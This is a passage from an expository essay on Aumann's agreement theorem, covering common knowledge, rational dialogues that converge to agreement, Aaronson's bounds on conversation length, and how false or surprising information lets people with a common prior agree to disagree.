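This is consistent with the theorem because their posteriors are not yet common knowledge. For all Bob knows, the ring is in box 4. Ann's hint would then have been "4–6", and she would have thought that Bob's hint might be "5–8", in which case his posterior would be 0. So Bob doesn't know that Ann knows his posterior. Aumann used an example with four worlds to make the same point, that it isn't enough for people to know each other's posteriors.

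We can find what *is* common knowledge by starting with Ann's cell, 123, and adding every cell of Bob's that overlaps it, which gives 1234. We then add every cell of Ann's that overlaps 1234, which brings in 5 and 6, and keep switching between the two partitions until nothing new comes in. Each switch corresponds to one more layer of "Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows". Here the process ends with all nine boxes, so the only common knowledge about the ring is that it is in one of them.

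If we do this from every world, we get a new partition, the finest common coarsening of the two. Each of its cells is a union of Ann's cells and also a union of Bob's cells, and no finer partition has that property. An event is common knowledge in a world if it holds throughout the merged cell that contains that world.

An equivalent definition makes it easier to see how common knowledge arises. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) describes an event as common knowledge when some true, self-evident event implies it. A self-evident event is one that everybody knows about whenever it happens, such as an announcement made in front of the whole group.

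An announcement like this can matter even if everybody already knew its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a barbecue where diners can see sauce on each other's faces but not on their own. Suppose exactly two of them are messy. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until all the messy diners have wiped their faces. Both messy diners already knew that somebody was messy. But when neither wipes at the first ring, each can infer that the other also sees a messy face. Each sees only one messy face besides their own, so the face the other sees must be theirs, and both wipe at the second ring. Without the announcement, neither could have learned anything from seeing the other sit still.

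### The proof

Let S be the merged cell that contains the actual world.

1. It is common knowledge that Ann's posterior for A is q₁, so she has that posterior in every world in S.
2. S consists of whole cells of Ann's, which don't overlap. For each of these cells C, P(A and C) = q₁ × P(C).
3. Adding these equations up over all the cells gives P(A and S) = q₁ × P(S). So the probability of A given S is q₁.
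4. S also consists of whole cells of Bob's, so by the same reasoning the probability of A given S is q₂.
5. Therefore q₁ = q₂.

Step 3 uses the sure-thing principle, by which a value shared by two disjoint cases also holds for their union. If Ann would think rain 60% likely whether she learned that the wind is from the west or that it isn't, she should think rain 60% likely before learning either.

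At steps 3 and 4, the two people apply the same prior P to the same event A and the same set S. So even if their evidence differs, their posteriors must equal the same number, which doesn't depend on either person's private information.

### Agreement about plain beliefs

Jonathan Cave and Michael Bacharach showed in the 1980s that the proof doesn't need probabilities. Bonanno and Nehring (1997), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, retell Bacharach's story of two detectives, Alice and Bob, who trained at the same police school and would draw the same conclusion from the same clues. They investigate a murder separately. The night before they have to report, they meet and tell each other whom they intend to arrest, but not why. If it is then common knowledge whom each will arrest, they will arrest the same person. The proof requires only that their shared method satisfies the sure-thing principle.

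This gives us a way to test rules for plain belief. Suppose two people use the same rule from the same starting point, and it is common knowledge whether each of them believes some statement. The test is whether the rule guarantees that either both believe it or neither does.

Under a simple threshold, a verdict that holds in every cell also holds in their union. If the statement is at least 90% probable in every cell, it is at least 90% probable in the union, and if it is below 90% in every cell, it is below 90% in the union. The same is true under a shared plausibility order, because the union's most plausible worlds come only from the most plausible worlds of the cells and include all of those from at least one cell.

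Leitgeb's 2013 rule fails the test. Suppose Ann learns whether the ball from the urn is green, while Bob learns nothing. Whatever the answer, she will believe that the ball isn't blue and he won't, and this difference can be common knowledge even though they have the same prior and follow the same rule. Goodman and Salow's rule allows the same thing in their coin-flipping example. In both cases, the people could still reach agreement about the probabilities by telling each other their own, but their plain beliefs can remain different.

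Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum objected to the general version of the theorem with their own example of two detectives. There are three suspects, A, B and C, and both detectives follow the same policy. If they can't rule anyone out, they arrest nobody. If they can rule out exactly one suspect, they arrest whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet. Columbo has ruled out either B or C, and either way he will arrest A. Maigret has no clues and will arrest nobody. All this can be common knowledge, so they agree to disagree.

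The policy violates Bacharach's form of the sure-thing principle, but Moses and Nachum thought this form too strong because it requires Columbo to have a plan for being in Maigret's state of knowledge. Maigret knows that Columbo has ruled somebody out but doesn't know whom, and Columbo could never be in that state himself.

Pacuit (2011), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence Lecture 7*, presents a version by Dov Samet that avoids this problem. If Bob knows that Alice knows at least as much as he does, and knows what she has decided, he should decide the same. This doesn't require anyone to imagine an impossible state of knowledge. Maigret knows that Columbo has all his information and more, and will arrest A, so by Samet's principle Maigret should arrest A too. That seems right, and it suggests that the fault was in the detectives' policy. The problem never affected Aumann's own theorem,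 because for probabilities the sure-thing principle follows from arithmetic.

### How talking makes opinions common knowledge

*Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2022) points out that Aumann's theorem is about a single moment. The theorem doesn't explain how posteriors become common knowledge, though Aumann did sketch an answer. Suppose two people think every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, and each privately watches one toss. One sees heads and gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and the other sees tails and gives it 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

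If neither person knows how many tosses the other watched, they might have to exchange several rounds of estimates, because someone who saw three heads and a tail would also estimate 2/3.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that two people with the same prior and finite partitions always end up with the same posterior if they take turns stating their current posteriors and each updates on what the other says. They don't need to mention their evidence.

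Ann and Bob can do this with the ring. The example comes from Liang's (2022) lecture notes in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, where the two people speak at the same time. The third column shows which boxes a listener with no hint would still think possible.

| Statement | Boxes it publicly rules out | Publicly possible | Possible for Ann | Possible for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | 1–9 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
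| Ann says 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1–6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Bob says 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1–4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Ann says 1/3 again | 4 | 1–3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Bob says 1/3 | None | 1–3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

When Ann first says 1/3, she shows that her hint wasn't "7–9", since she would then have said 0. Bob knew that already. When Bob says 1/2, he shows that his hint was "1–4", which Ann knew already. So neither has learned anything new about the ring yet.

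But Bob's statement was public, like the cook's announcement, so it changes what he can learn from Ann's next statement. If the ring were in box 4, Ann's hint would have been "4–6". She would have realized where the ring was when Bob said 1/2, and she would have said 1. Instead she repeats 1/3, so Bob rules out box 4 and moves from 1/2 to 1/3. It is now common knowledge that the ring is in box 1, 2 or 3 and that both their probabilities are 1/3.

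Here they end up with the same probability they would have reached by telling each other their hints. That doesn't always happen. Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a fair coin and see only their own result, and the event is that the two coins match. Whatever they see, each gives the event a probability of 1/2. They learn nothing by repeating these probabilities to each other, although they would know whether the coins match if they shared their results.

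Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare in the sense that they depend on exact coincidences in the prior. If Bob's coin lands heads 51% of the time, Ann's probability will be 51% if she saw heads and 49% if she saw tails, so her number reveals what she saw.

### What can change and what can't

The theorem can apply to people whose beliefs are revisable, because it concerns the probabilities they assign at one time, given the information they have then. Two people can have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities even if new evidence might change those probabilities tomorrow.

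Bob's case shows why this is a mistake. He stated an opinion on good grounds and withdrew it two statements later, though he had made no error. His first opinion was defeasible in the same way as Ann's conclusion about Tweety. The theorem doesn't require opinions to be permanent, and in the version with a conversation, people reach agreement by withdrawing them.

The theorem does require stability in three other respects. Ann's and Bob's information only grows, so a box that one of them has ruled out stays ruled out. Nothing they learn is false, so neither of them ever rules out the box with the ring in it. And the event is fixed, since they are asking about the same boxes throughout and nobody moves the ring while they talk.

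Opinions can change a lot within these limits. Bonanno and Nehring describe two scientists who agree on the probabilities of seven possible laws of nature and then run different experiments. Both start out 75% confident of a hypothesis. After the experiments, one is at 86% and the other at 71%. They email each other their numbers, and each rules out one more law. The first scientist drops to 78% while the second rises to 88%. After another exchange, the second also drops to 78%, and they agree. The second scientist's confidence has gone down, up and down again, although her list of possible laws only got shorter. Everything the scientists learned was true, but both ended up slightly more confident than when they started of a hypothesis that was false.

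Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved in *Rational Dialogues* that any finite sequence of stated opinions could come from two perfectly rational people with the same prior, as long as neither states a probability of 0 or 1. One of them could be 99.9999% sure that something is true and, at her next turn, 99.9999% sure that it is false.

A simple case shows how to construct these conversations. A bag contains 12 tickets. Three are blue and win a prize, one is blue and wins nothing, and eight are red and win nothing. Somebody draws a blue ticket and shows its colour only to Bob. Ann says that the chance of a prize is 1/4. Bob says 3/4. Ann infers that the ticket is blue, since otherwise Bob would have said 0, and changes her answer to 3/4. The red tickets serve only to lower Ann's starting estimate, and Bob's answer eliminates them. To build a longer conversation, one works backwards from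 the end, at each step adding possibilities that give the earlier speaker the desired opinion and that the next speaker can eliminate.

So nobody can tell from a finite record of changing opinions that the two people are irrational, or that they had different priors. The exception is that if one of them gives the event probability 1, the other has to agree immediately. What people learn in this framework is true, so the other person can treat a claim of certainty as a proof.

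People with the same prior also can't predict which way they will disagree next. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson imagines that Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 and Alice thinks there is a 90% chance. After Alice tells Bob her number, she should expect his next number to be 90% on average, rather than the 10% or 15% one might guess. He will have the information her number conveys as well as his own, and if she could predict that this would leave him below 90% on average, she should already have lowered her own estimate.

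### Why the conversation must end

In a finite model, the conversation can't go on forever, however freely opinions swing. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, explains that whenever a statement tells somebody something new, it splits one of their cells. The pieces never rejoin, because these ideal reasoners forget nothing, and a finite set can be split only a finite number of times.

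It remains to show that when the splitting stops, the two people agree. Look again at the boxes that are publicly possible.

1. Each statement either removes some boxes from this list or leaves it alone. No box ever returns to it, and the box with the ring in it always stays.
2. The list is finite, so it can shrink only a finite number of times. Eventually Ann makes a statement that removes nothing, and then so does Bob.
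3. If Ann's statement removes nothing, she would have said the same thing for every box on the list. The same goes for Bob.
4. Both of their posteriors are then common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

Step 1 requires that information only grow and that every statement be true. If Bob could forget that he had ruled out box 4, he might go back to 1/2, and the two of them could repeat the same exchange indefinitely. If a false statement could remove the right box, the list might end up empty. Step 4 requires a fixed event because the two posteriors must be about the same event.

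Liang reports that the number of steps is less than the number of Ann's cells plus the number of Bob's, so less than six for the ring. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number n, two people can repeat the same conflicting opinions for n − 1 steps and then suddenly agree, so repetition doesn't prove that they are ignoring each other. Ann's saying 1/3 twice was a small example of this.

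With infinitely many possible worlds, the two people may keep getting closer to agreement without ever reaching it. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) describes Lars Tyge Nielsen's result that, in this case, their posteriors converge to the same value with probability 1 if everything relevant that one person knows eventually reaches the other. The paper also proves that people who approximately learn each other's posteriors end up with approximately equal ones. Crescenzi (2021) extended the work on dialogues to like-minded people who don't have probabilities, with no limit on the number of worlds.

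### How long it takes

Aaronson's proof largely rules out the length of the conversation as the reason honest and rational people go on disagreeing in practice. When he began to study the question, he suspected that it was the reason, because a "finite" conversation could still last longer than a human lifetime.

He asked how many messages two people need before their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. The answer is at most

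1 / (δ × ε²).

For example, the two people never need more than 64 messages to get within 1/4 of each other with probability at least 3/4. The formula doesn't include the number of possible worlds, so this limit is the same however much they know.

In each possible world, the current speaker would state some probability. The proof squares these probabilities and averages the squares over all the worlds, weighted by the prior. This average never falls from one statement to the next, and it stops rising when the speakers agree. In the ring example, it is 2/27 for Ann's first statement, 3/27 for Bob's first, and 4/27 for each of their second statements.

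In general, each new speaker has all the information in the previous speaker's number, plus some of their own. The average squared estimate therefore rises at each step by exactly the average squared difference between the two speakers' estimates. As long as those estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the rise is more than δ × ε². Probabilities are never above 1, so the average of their squares can't be either, and there can be at most 1 / (δ × ε²) such steps.

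Although Bob's confidence fell, the average square rose over the conversation. It measures how informative the speaker's opinions are across all the worlds, and it can't go down as long as nobody loses information.

The bound assumes that there are finitely many possible worlds and that the two people have the same prior, report their estimates honestly, and never forget a message. It also assumes that each knows how the other's information depends on the world, and that neither ever rules out the actual world. The probability of success is calculated from their shared prior, so they may not reach near-agreement if the actual world is one they both thought extremely unlikely. Aaronson conjectures that guaranteeing near-agreement in *every* world can take about as long a conversation as telling each other everything they know.

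Even a short exchange of messages can also require a lot of thinking. To interpret Ann's "1/3", Bob had to work out what she would have said if the ring had been in each of the other boxes. A forum post, *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, objects that outside very simple cases this requires exact knowledge of the other person's partition, and that one mistake ruins everything that follows. Aaronson found a way for people with limited computing power to imitate the process, using an amount of computation that doesn't grow with how much they know. But that amount is exponential in 1 / (δ³ × ε⁶), which is already 262,144 when ε and δ are both 1/4, and he admits that the procedure is not practical. For real people it would usually be much easier to tell each other their evidence.

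Aaronson thought his result left different priors as the most important explanation for lasting disagreement. John Harsanyi, however, had argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann had already remarked that his own theorem might be evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. He didn't think the evidence was conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

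When someone insists that her prior differs from Bob's, Aaronson asks where it came from. If it came from her upbringing, she had an earlier prior, from before that influence, and she should treat the upbringing as evidence. If it came from her genes, he asks how much she should trust an opinion that she would not have held with different genes. This is a good reason for her to be less confident in her prior, but it doesn't prove that she and Bob have the same prior, which the theorem requires.

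## When something taken as known turns out to be false

Aumann's theorem is about what people know, and nobody can know something false. But people are sometimes completely sure of falsehoods, and they often suspect each other of it. In *How We Can Agree to Disagree*, Collins argues that a theory of agreement should instead be about full belief (giving a statement probability 1), and that the theorem then loses its force.

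In the ring example, each person's cell always contained the box with the ring in it. Collins drops that requirement and keeps the rest. People still have a set of worlds they think possible, and they are still right about what they themselves believe, but that set may not include the actual world.

### Doxastic blindspots

Suppose Bob is sure that it's raining, and it isn't. Ann can believe that Bob is wrong, but Bob can't, even though it's true, because he would have to believe both that it is raining and that it isn't. Collins calls a world a doxastic (belief-related) blindspot for a person if, in that world, she would be sure that it was not the actual one. The world in which Bob is wrong about the rain is a blindspot for him but not for Ann.

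Collins's main example has three possible worlds and two people, i and j, called Ida and Jon here. Ida thinks the worlds are equally likely and rules none out. Jon rules out world 3 and would do so even if it were the actual world, so it is a blindspot for him.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida's probabilities | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Jon's probabilities | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

These probabilities are both their priors and their posteriors, and Ida and Jon would hold them in any of the three worlds. Both understand this, so it is common belief that Ida gives world 1 a probability of 1/3 and Jon gives it 1/2. Each is sure of this, sure that the other is sure of it, and so on. They agree to disagree because Ida thinks Jon may have been wrong to rule out world 3.

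Collins takes world 1 to be the actual one, so Jon isn't wrong about world 3. Neither Jon nor Ida believes anything false. They can disagree openly just because Ida thinks Jon *might* be mistaken.

### A theorem about common belief

Collins also proves a version of Aumann's theorem for belief. If two people have the same prior, each gives prior probability 0 to her own blindspots, and their posteriors for an event are common belief, then those posteriors are equal.

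The proof is nearly the same as Aumann's. We alternately add the states Ann and Bob think possible until there are none left to add, and Ann has the same posterior throughout the resulting set S. But besides her cells, S may now contain some of her blindspots, which are states that belong to none of the sets she would think possible. If these blindspots have a prior probability of 0, they don't affect the average, so the probability of the event given S still equals her posterior. The same goes for Bob.

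The theorem needs the condition about blindspots. Suppose Jon and Ida both start with a prior of 1/3 for each world, but Jon comes to rule out world 3 whichever world is actual. He conditionalizes on "world 1 or world 2" and gives world 3 a probability of 0, while Ida stays at 1/3. All of this can be common belief, so they can disagree this way even with the same prior.

A sensible person can give some prior probability to her own future mistakes. Some Bayesians would disagree, appealing to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. It says, roughly, that if you are certain you will later have some probability for a statement, you should have that probability now. Someone who follows it can't think there is a chance that she will become certain of a falsehood, so she must give her own blindspots a prior probability of 0. But Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points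 out that the principle has clear counterexamples unless it covers only people who are sure to update on truths. For example, if you expect that a few drinks tonight will make you certain you can drive home safely, you shouldn't be certain of it now.

Collins's main argument doesn't depend on this. If people give their own blindspots a probability of 0, and Ida and Jon have the same prior, then each must also give 0 to the *other's* blindspots. Jon must give 0 to world 3, but Ida has no more reason to do so than for any other world. Collins concludes that two people with beliefs about each other's beliefs can't coherently have equal priors, and that the agreement theorem, "though perfectly correct, is vacuous".

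"Vacuous" is a little too strong. If Ida were sure that Jon never makes this kind of mistake, she wouldn't contradict herself and the theorem would apply to them, though it would still apply to very few people.

Samet (1990), in *Ignoring ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree*, had already stated a similar result. His main theorem is that Aumann's result holds even if people don't always know that they don't know something. He then lets people "know" falsehoods as well, and says agreement still follows if the prior gives probability 0 to the worlds where something a person "knows" is false. He thought this condition plausible because a person considers what she "knows" to be true, so her prior would rule those worlds out.

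Collins objects that this ignores the difference between a person's view of herself and other people's view of her. Ida can think Jon is wrong about world 3, even though Jon can't think so himself. Samet's reason also seems to support a posterior of 0 rather than a prior of 0, since Jon may have taken world 3 seriously before he ruled it out.

### Updating only on how things seem

Collins expects some economists to reply that people can't go wrong if they update only on how things seem to them. They would say Ann may be mistaken that an object is yellow, but surely not that it *looks* yellow. This resembles the earlier Bayesian reply that Ann learned only that her friend *said* Tweety swims.

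Collins answers that people want beliefs about the world, not just about their own experiences, and that moving between the two is notoriously hard. The phenomenalists tried to translate ordinary talk about objects into the language of experience and failed.

But a Bayesian needs only a probability, not a translation. Her probability that the object is yellow given that it looks yellow can be less than 1. In Jon's case the policy works well. He would rule out world 3 in all three worlds, so in all three it would seem to him that world 3 was not actual. This appearance is therefore no evidence against world 3. If he shares Ida's prior and updates only on the appearance, his probability stays at 1/3, and they agree.

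People who follow this policy never become certain of anything beyond appearances, so they have to give up the ordinary practice of learning facts about the world and reasoning from them. Each also has to be sure that the other is following the policy. If Ida suspects that Jon has ruled out world 3 outright, they may disagree even if he hasn't.

### Four hidden assumptions

Lederman argues that Aaronson, in blaming lasting disagreement mainly on different priors, overlooks several other explanations. Aumann's framework makes four things common knowledge that the usual statement of the theorem doesn't mention:

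1. which prior the two people share;
2. that they update by conditionalization;
3. that whenever one of them knows something, she knows that she knows it;
4. that they update only on truths.

Lederman gives counterexamples in which people have the same prior, conditionalize, know what they know, and update on truths. They lack only common knowledge of one of these facts.

In the first example, somebody picks a number from 1 to 6. Evens learns whether it is 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6, and Odds learns whether it is 1–3 or 4–6. Evens always starts by giving every number the same probability. Odds does too if the number is 1, 2 or 3, but otherwise he starts by giving 5 a probability of 4/9 and every other number 1/9. Suppose the number is 1, so they have the same prior. Evens thinks the probability that the number is even is 1/2, whichever pair he learns. Odds thinks it is 1/3, and he would also have thought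 so if he had learned "4–6", because 4 and 6 would then have had 2/9 of a total of 6/9. Both opinions are therefore common knowledge, although they differ.

Odds knows that they have the same prior, but for all he knows the number is 3. In that case Evens would think that the number might be 4 and that Odds might be using the other prior. Lederman gives another example in which two people *commonly know* that they share a prior, but not which one, and still end up at 2/3 and 1/2. This could happen to reasonable people if, say, the right prior depends on physical facts they don't know.

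Conditionalization works similarly. Arnheim and Diotima both start with equal probabilities for the numbers from 1 to 6. Arnheim learns whether the number is 1–3 or 4–6, and Diotima learns whether it is 1–2 or 3–6. Each then gives a probability that the number is 1 or 6. Arnheim says 1/3 in either case. Diotima correctly says 1/2 after learning that the number is 1–2. After learning that it is 3–6, she should say 1/4, but she overestimates the chance of a 6 and says 1/2 again. When the number is 1, she makes no mistake, yet it is still common knowledge that she says 1/2 and Arnheim says 1/3. If she always conditionalized, Arnheim wouldn't know her opinion, because he couldn't rule out 3, for which she would say 1/4.

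In the third example, Clarisse looks at a distant rectangle and can't see differences of less than 0.6 cm in height or width. If it is a 10 cm square, she can't rule out a 10.5 cm square, but she can rule out a rectangle of 11 by 10.5 cm. If it were the 10.5 cm square, she couldn't rule out the 11 by 10.5 cm rectangle. So in the first case, she knows that it isn't that rectangle, but she doesn't know that she knows.

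An eight-sided die determines what Clarisse sees, and five of the eight outcomes count as extreme. Walter sees nothing and gives "extreme" a probability of 5/8. Clarisse gives it 1/2 whatever she sees. Aumann's proof sums over information cells that don't overlap, but Clarisse's cells do overlap, so a probability of 1/2 in every cell needn't mean 1/2 overall. On two of the outcomes, the experimenters also show Clarisse a card, after which she does know what she knows. Walter can't tell that this has happened, and they still disagree.

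### Doubting that the other person is right

Lederman's fourth assumption is that people commonly know they update only on truths. It fails in Collins's example, which has two worlds, α and β, each with a prior probability of 1/2. In both worlds, a woman called Yes becomes certain of β and a man called No becomes certain of α. They have the same prior, conditionalize, and know what they themselves believe. It is common belief that she gives β a probability of 1 and he gives it 0, so one of them must have updated on a falsehood.

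Now replace No with Maybe, who learns nothing and stays at 1/2. If β is the actual world, neither Yes nor Maybe believes anything false. They still agree to disagree, because Maybe thinks the world might be α, in which case Yes would be just as certain of β. Maybe can't treat Yes's certainty as a proof, as listeners could in the conversations of the last section, because he doesn't trust Yes to be certain only of truths. Lederman suggests that sceptics about the external world are in Maybe's position relative to people who are sure they aren't dreaming.

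Whether people like Yes are fully rational depends on what counts as evidence. Some Bayesians, following Leonard Savage, think a rational person can be certain of a falsehood. On their view, two people can commonly know that they are both rational and still disagree. Others hold that evidence has to be true, so anyone who conditionalizes on a falsehood is not fully rational. Lederman says people who hold this second view could still call such a person reasonable.

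A public disagreement doesn't prove that the people involved have different priors. Of Lederman's four assumptions, the one about truth probably fails most often, because one person can easily come to suspect that another has got a fact wrong.

### When people agree on a mistake

Trusting the other person can also be dangerous. In *Deludedly Agreeing to Agree*, Hellman (2013) describes two traders, Anne and Bob, and nine equally likely states of the world. Anne learns whether the state is 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Bob is supposed to learn whether it is 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, but he relies on a faulty device that reports "4–6" when the state is in 1–3. A company will do well only in states 4 and 9. Each trader buys shares if they put the probability of the company doing well at 0.3 or more, and otherwise sells.

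The actual state is 2, so the company will do badly.

| Day | Anne thinks possible | Anne | Bob thinks possible | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Sells, at 1/4 | 4, 5, 6 | Buys, at 1/3 |
| 2 | 4 | Buys, at 1 | 4, 5, 6 | Buys, at 1/3 |
| 3 | 4 | Buys, at 1 | 4 | Buys, at 1 |

Anne reasons that Bob would have sold if he had learned "1–3", so on the second day she is certain that the state is 4. When she buys, Bob infers the same thing from her, and they now agree completely on a false belief. Anne was better off before she learned anything from Bob. If everyone's information is true, learning more never leads a rational person to a choice that is worse judged by her earlier beliefs, but this guarantee fails when information can be false. Hellman remarks that Anne arguably went wrong in taking Bob's behaviour at face value.

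His main result is about when false beliefs allow open disagreement. He first widens the definition of a common prior. A set of probabilities counts as a person's prior if conditionalizing it on what she thinks possible yields her posterior, even if she wrongly excludes the actual world. By this definition Ida and Jon have a common prior, which assigns 1/3 to each world, though Collins would say they don't. So whether their disagreement comes from different priors or from a mistake depends partly on how "common prior" is defined.

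Hellman then asks whether two such people can find a bet that each expects to win, when it is common belief that they both expect to win. They can if one gives an event probability 2/3 and the other gives it 1/2. He proves that people with a common prior in his sense can't find such a bet if they have what he calls weak common belief in truth. To check for this condition, we follow chains like "Anne thinks it possible that Bob thinks it possible that…" from world to world. The condition holds if some chain enters a group of worlds that no chain leaves and that contains nobody's blindspots. Aumann's proof works inside that group, so the two opinions are equal there. Since each person's opinion is the same at every world the chains reach, the two opinions must be equal at all of those worlds.

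Ida and Jon fail the condition because every chain can return to world 3. Ida never stops suspecting Jon.

In another of Hellman's examples, both people are mistaken in the same worlds. Each is certain of something that the other rules out, but believes that the other shares her general view, so they cannot agree that they disagree.

Tarbush (2011), in *Generalisation of Samet's (2010) agreement theorem*, starts from Samet's principle that you should copy the decision of someone who has at least as much information as you. He proves that people who may have false information still can't agree to disagree, provided the group includes a "dummy", someone who rules out nothing that the others think possible.

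Tarbush noticed that, worryingly, the theorem requires two people to make the same decision even if one is always certain of a statement and the other is always certain of its negation, like Yes and No. The dummy thinks both are better informed than she is, so she has to copy both, which she can do only if they decide alike. One way to read this is that their decisions can't depend on the statement at all, which would make agreement trivial. It seems better to restrict Samet's principle, because someone who has ruled out more worlds than you isn't worth copying if they may have ruled out the wrong ones.

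### Surprises

Problems can also arise when people learn something true that they had been certain was false. Ordinary conditionalization doesn't work in this case, so Yang and Brandenburger use the families of distributions that gave Ann backup probabilities in case Tweety was none of her four birds.

We can tell their example with a ring in one of four boxes, a, b, c or d. Alice and Bob are both certain that it is in d. A friend tells Alice whether it is in one of a and d or in one of b and c. He tells Bob whether or not it is in d. Each of them has an opinion ready for each case:

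| Person | What the friend says | Where she or he is certain the ring is |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | "a or d" | d |
| Alice | "b or c" | b |
| Bob | "d" | d |
| Bob | "Not d" | c |

The ring is in b. Alice hears "b or c" and gives b a probability of 1. Bob hears "not d" and gives b a probability of 0. Moreover, their disagreement is common certainty, meaning common belief where belief is probability 1:

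- Alice is certain of Bob's opinion, because he gives b a probability of 0 whatever he hears.
- Bob is certain that the ring is in c. In that case Alice has heard "b or c" and is certain of b, so he is certain of her opinion.
- Alice is certain that the ring is in b, in which case Bob has heard "not d". So she is certain that he is certain of her opinion, and the same reasoning repeats at every further level.

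This doesn't contradict Aumann, because Bob doesn't *know* Alice's opinion. He gives box a zero probability, but nothing he has heard rules it out. If the ring were there, Alice would have heard "a or d" and given b a probability of 0.

Their common prior doesn't force them to agree either. Aumann's proof multiplies Alice's posterior by the prior probability of her cell. The cell "b or c" had prior probability 0, so the product is 0 whatever her posterior is. Two people with the same prior can therefore disagree by any amount after learning something they were both certain wouldn't happen.

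Yang and Brandenburger prove that common certainty of two people's probabilities for an event does make those probabilities equal, given three conditions:

- Certainty reflection: each person is certain of her own probabilities.
- 1-closedness: if some information would make her certain of something more specific, then the more specific thing is also information that she could have.
- Local consistency: given the most specific information that both of them could have in the actual world, they have the same probabilities.

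Alice and Bob don't need to share a prior to agree. In a second example, Alice starts out certain that the answer is a or b, and Bob that it is c or d. But both would give a and b equal probabilities if they learned that it was one of those two, and that is enough for them to agree when the answer is a or b.

The example of Alice and Bob with the ring violates the second condition. Alice becomes certain that the ring is in b, but her friend could not have told her "it's in b". Yang and Brandenburger describe a repair in which anything a person would be certain of counts as possible information. After the repair, no world remains where Alice gives b a probability of 1 and Bob gives it 0. But either of them could now have the information "b or c", and given that, Alice would be certain of b and Bob of c, so the third condition fails. Yang and Brandenburger say that the repair uncovers a disagreement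 that already existed, and that local consistency therefore has to hold *after* the repair.

### Can people meet these conditions?

Certainty about one's own probabilities is a fairly mild idealization, but 1-closedness is harder for people who revise their beliefs after surprises. A plausibility order is meant to let them draw conclusions that go beyond what they have just learned. When Ann used one and heard that Tweety swims, she concluded that Tweety was a penguin, though nobody had said so.

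The repair also changes the story. If the ring is in b, Bob has that information in the repaired model, but in the original story he heard only "not d" and was certain the ring was in c. So the repair isn't reasoning that Bob could use to correct himself.

Local consistency seems the least likely of the three. People with similar training may expect the same things, and they have many chances to compare their expectations. They have far fewer chances to discuss what they would think if something they were certain of turned out to be false, and sharing a prior doesn't ensure that they would agree about this.

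If people would react the same way to every possible surprise, the problem goes away. Suppose Bob had Alice's plausibility order, with d first, then b, then c and a. On hearing "not d" he would have been certain of b, as she was. If the ring had been in c, both would have been wrong, but they would have agreed. Yang and Brandenburger also show that local consistency alone is enough when the two probabilities are common *knowledge*. So to agree after true but surprising news, people need to share more than a prior, but their conclusions don't have to be true.

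### Approximate agreement

Real people are seldom certain of one another's opinions. Monderer and Samet suggested in 1989 that near-certainty might be enough. A person *p*-believes a statement if she gives it a probability of at least *p*. A statement is common *p*-belief if everyone *p*-believes it, everyone *p*-believes that everyone does, and so on. They proved that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common *p*-belief, those posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − *p*). Neeman (1993), in *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, reduced the limit to 1 − *p* and gave an example in which the posteriors differ by exactly that amount.

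Two people can reach the limit. Suppose a bag holds eleven balls: one red, nine green and one blue. Somebody draws a green ball, tells Ann that it isn't blue, and tells Bob that it isn't red. Ann gives "it isn't blue" a probability of 1, and Bob gives it 9/10. Whenever the ball is green, both are 90% sure that it is, so their opinions are common 0.9-belief, and they differ by exactly 0.1.

*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* measures closeness to common knowledge differently, by how nearly each person can recognize the event that settles both opinions. Here that event is "green", and the nearest event Ann can recognize is "red or green", which is too large by one ball in nine. The paper shows how to convert this measure into a weak form of common *p*-belief and back, and its theorems also cover infinitely many worlds and noisy messages.

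*Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* extends the 1 − *p* limit to people whose degrees of belief aren't ordinary probabilities. There must be a way to add the degrees and to order them, though some pairs may be incomparable. The degrees must also satisfy a form of the sure-thing principle. If a statement's plausibility lies between two values in each of several non-overlapping cases, it must also lie between them when we combine the cases. The proof also needs either a suitable way to multiply degrees or some further conditions on how they compare. Where these requirements fail, the theorem usually fails or becomes trivial.

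The extended theorem covers families of distributions like Alice's and Bob's. But for such families, having a common prior means that Alice and Bob would need to have the same distribution as each other for every piece of information, surprising or not, and they didn't.

The limit comes from a fact about probabilities. If A makes B at least *p* probable, and B makes A at least *p* probable, then no event's probability given A differs from its probability given B by more than 1 − *p*. So if two bodies of information each make the other nearly certain, they must give every event nearly the same probability.

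The limit doesn't hold when information can be false. Yes and Maybe are certain of each other's opinions, so *p* is 1 and the limit is 0, yet they differ by 1/2. But the fact behind the limit still applies to them. Each person's opinion is the probability of the event given S minus her own blindspots, where S is the set from Collins's proof. If both people's blindspots are improbable, removing them leaves nearly the same set for each person. So if two people have a common prior in Hellman's sense, and each has a 1% chance under that prior, given S, of having ruled out the actual world, they can agree to disagree by only about one percentage point. Ida and Jon can differ by as much as 1/3 because Jon's blindspot has a prior probability of 1/3.

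## When a statement changes its truth or revision never settles

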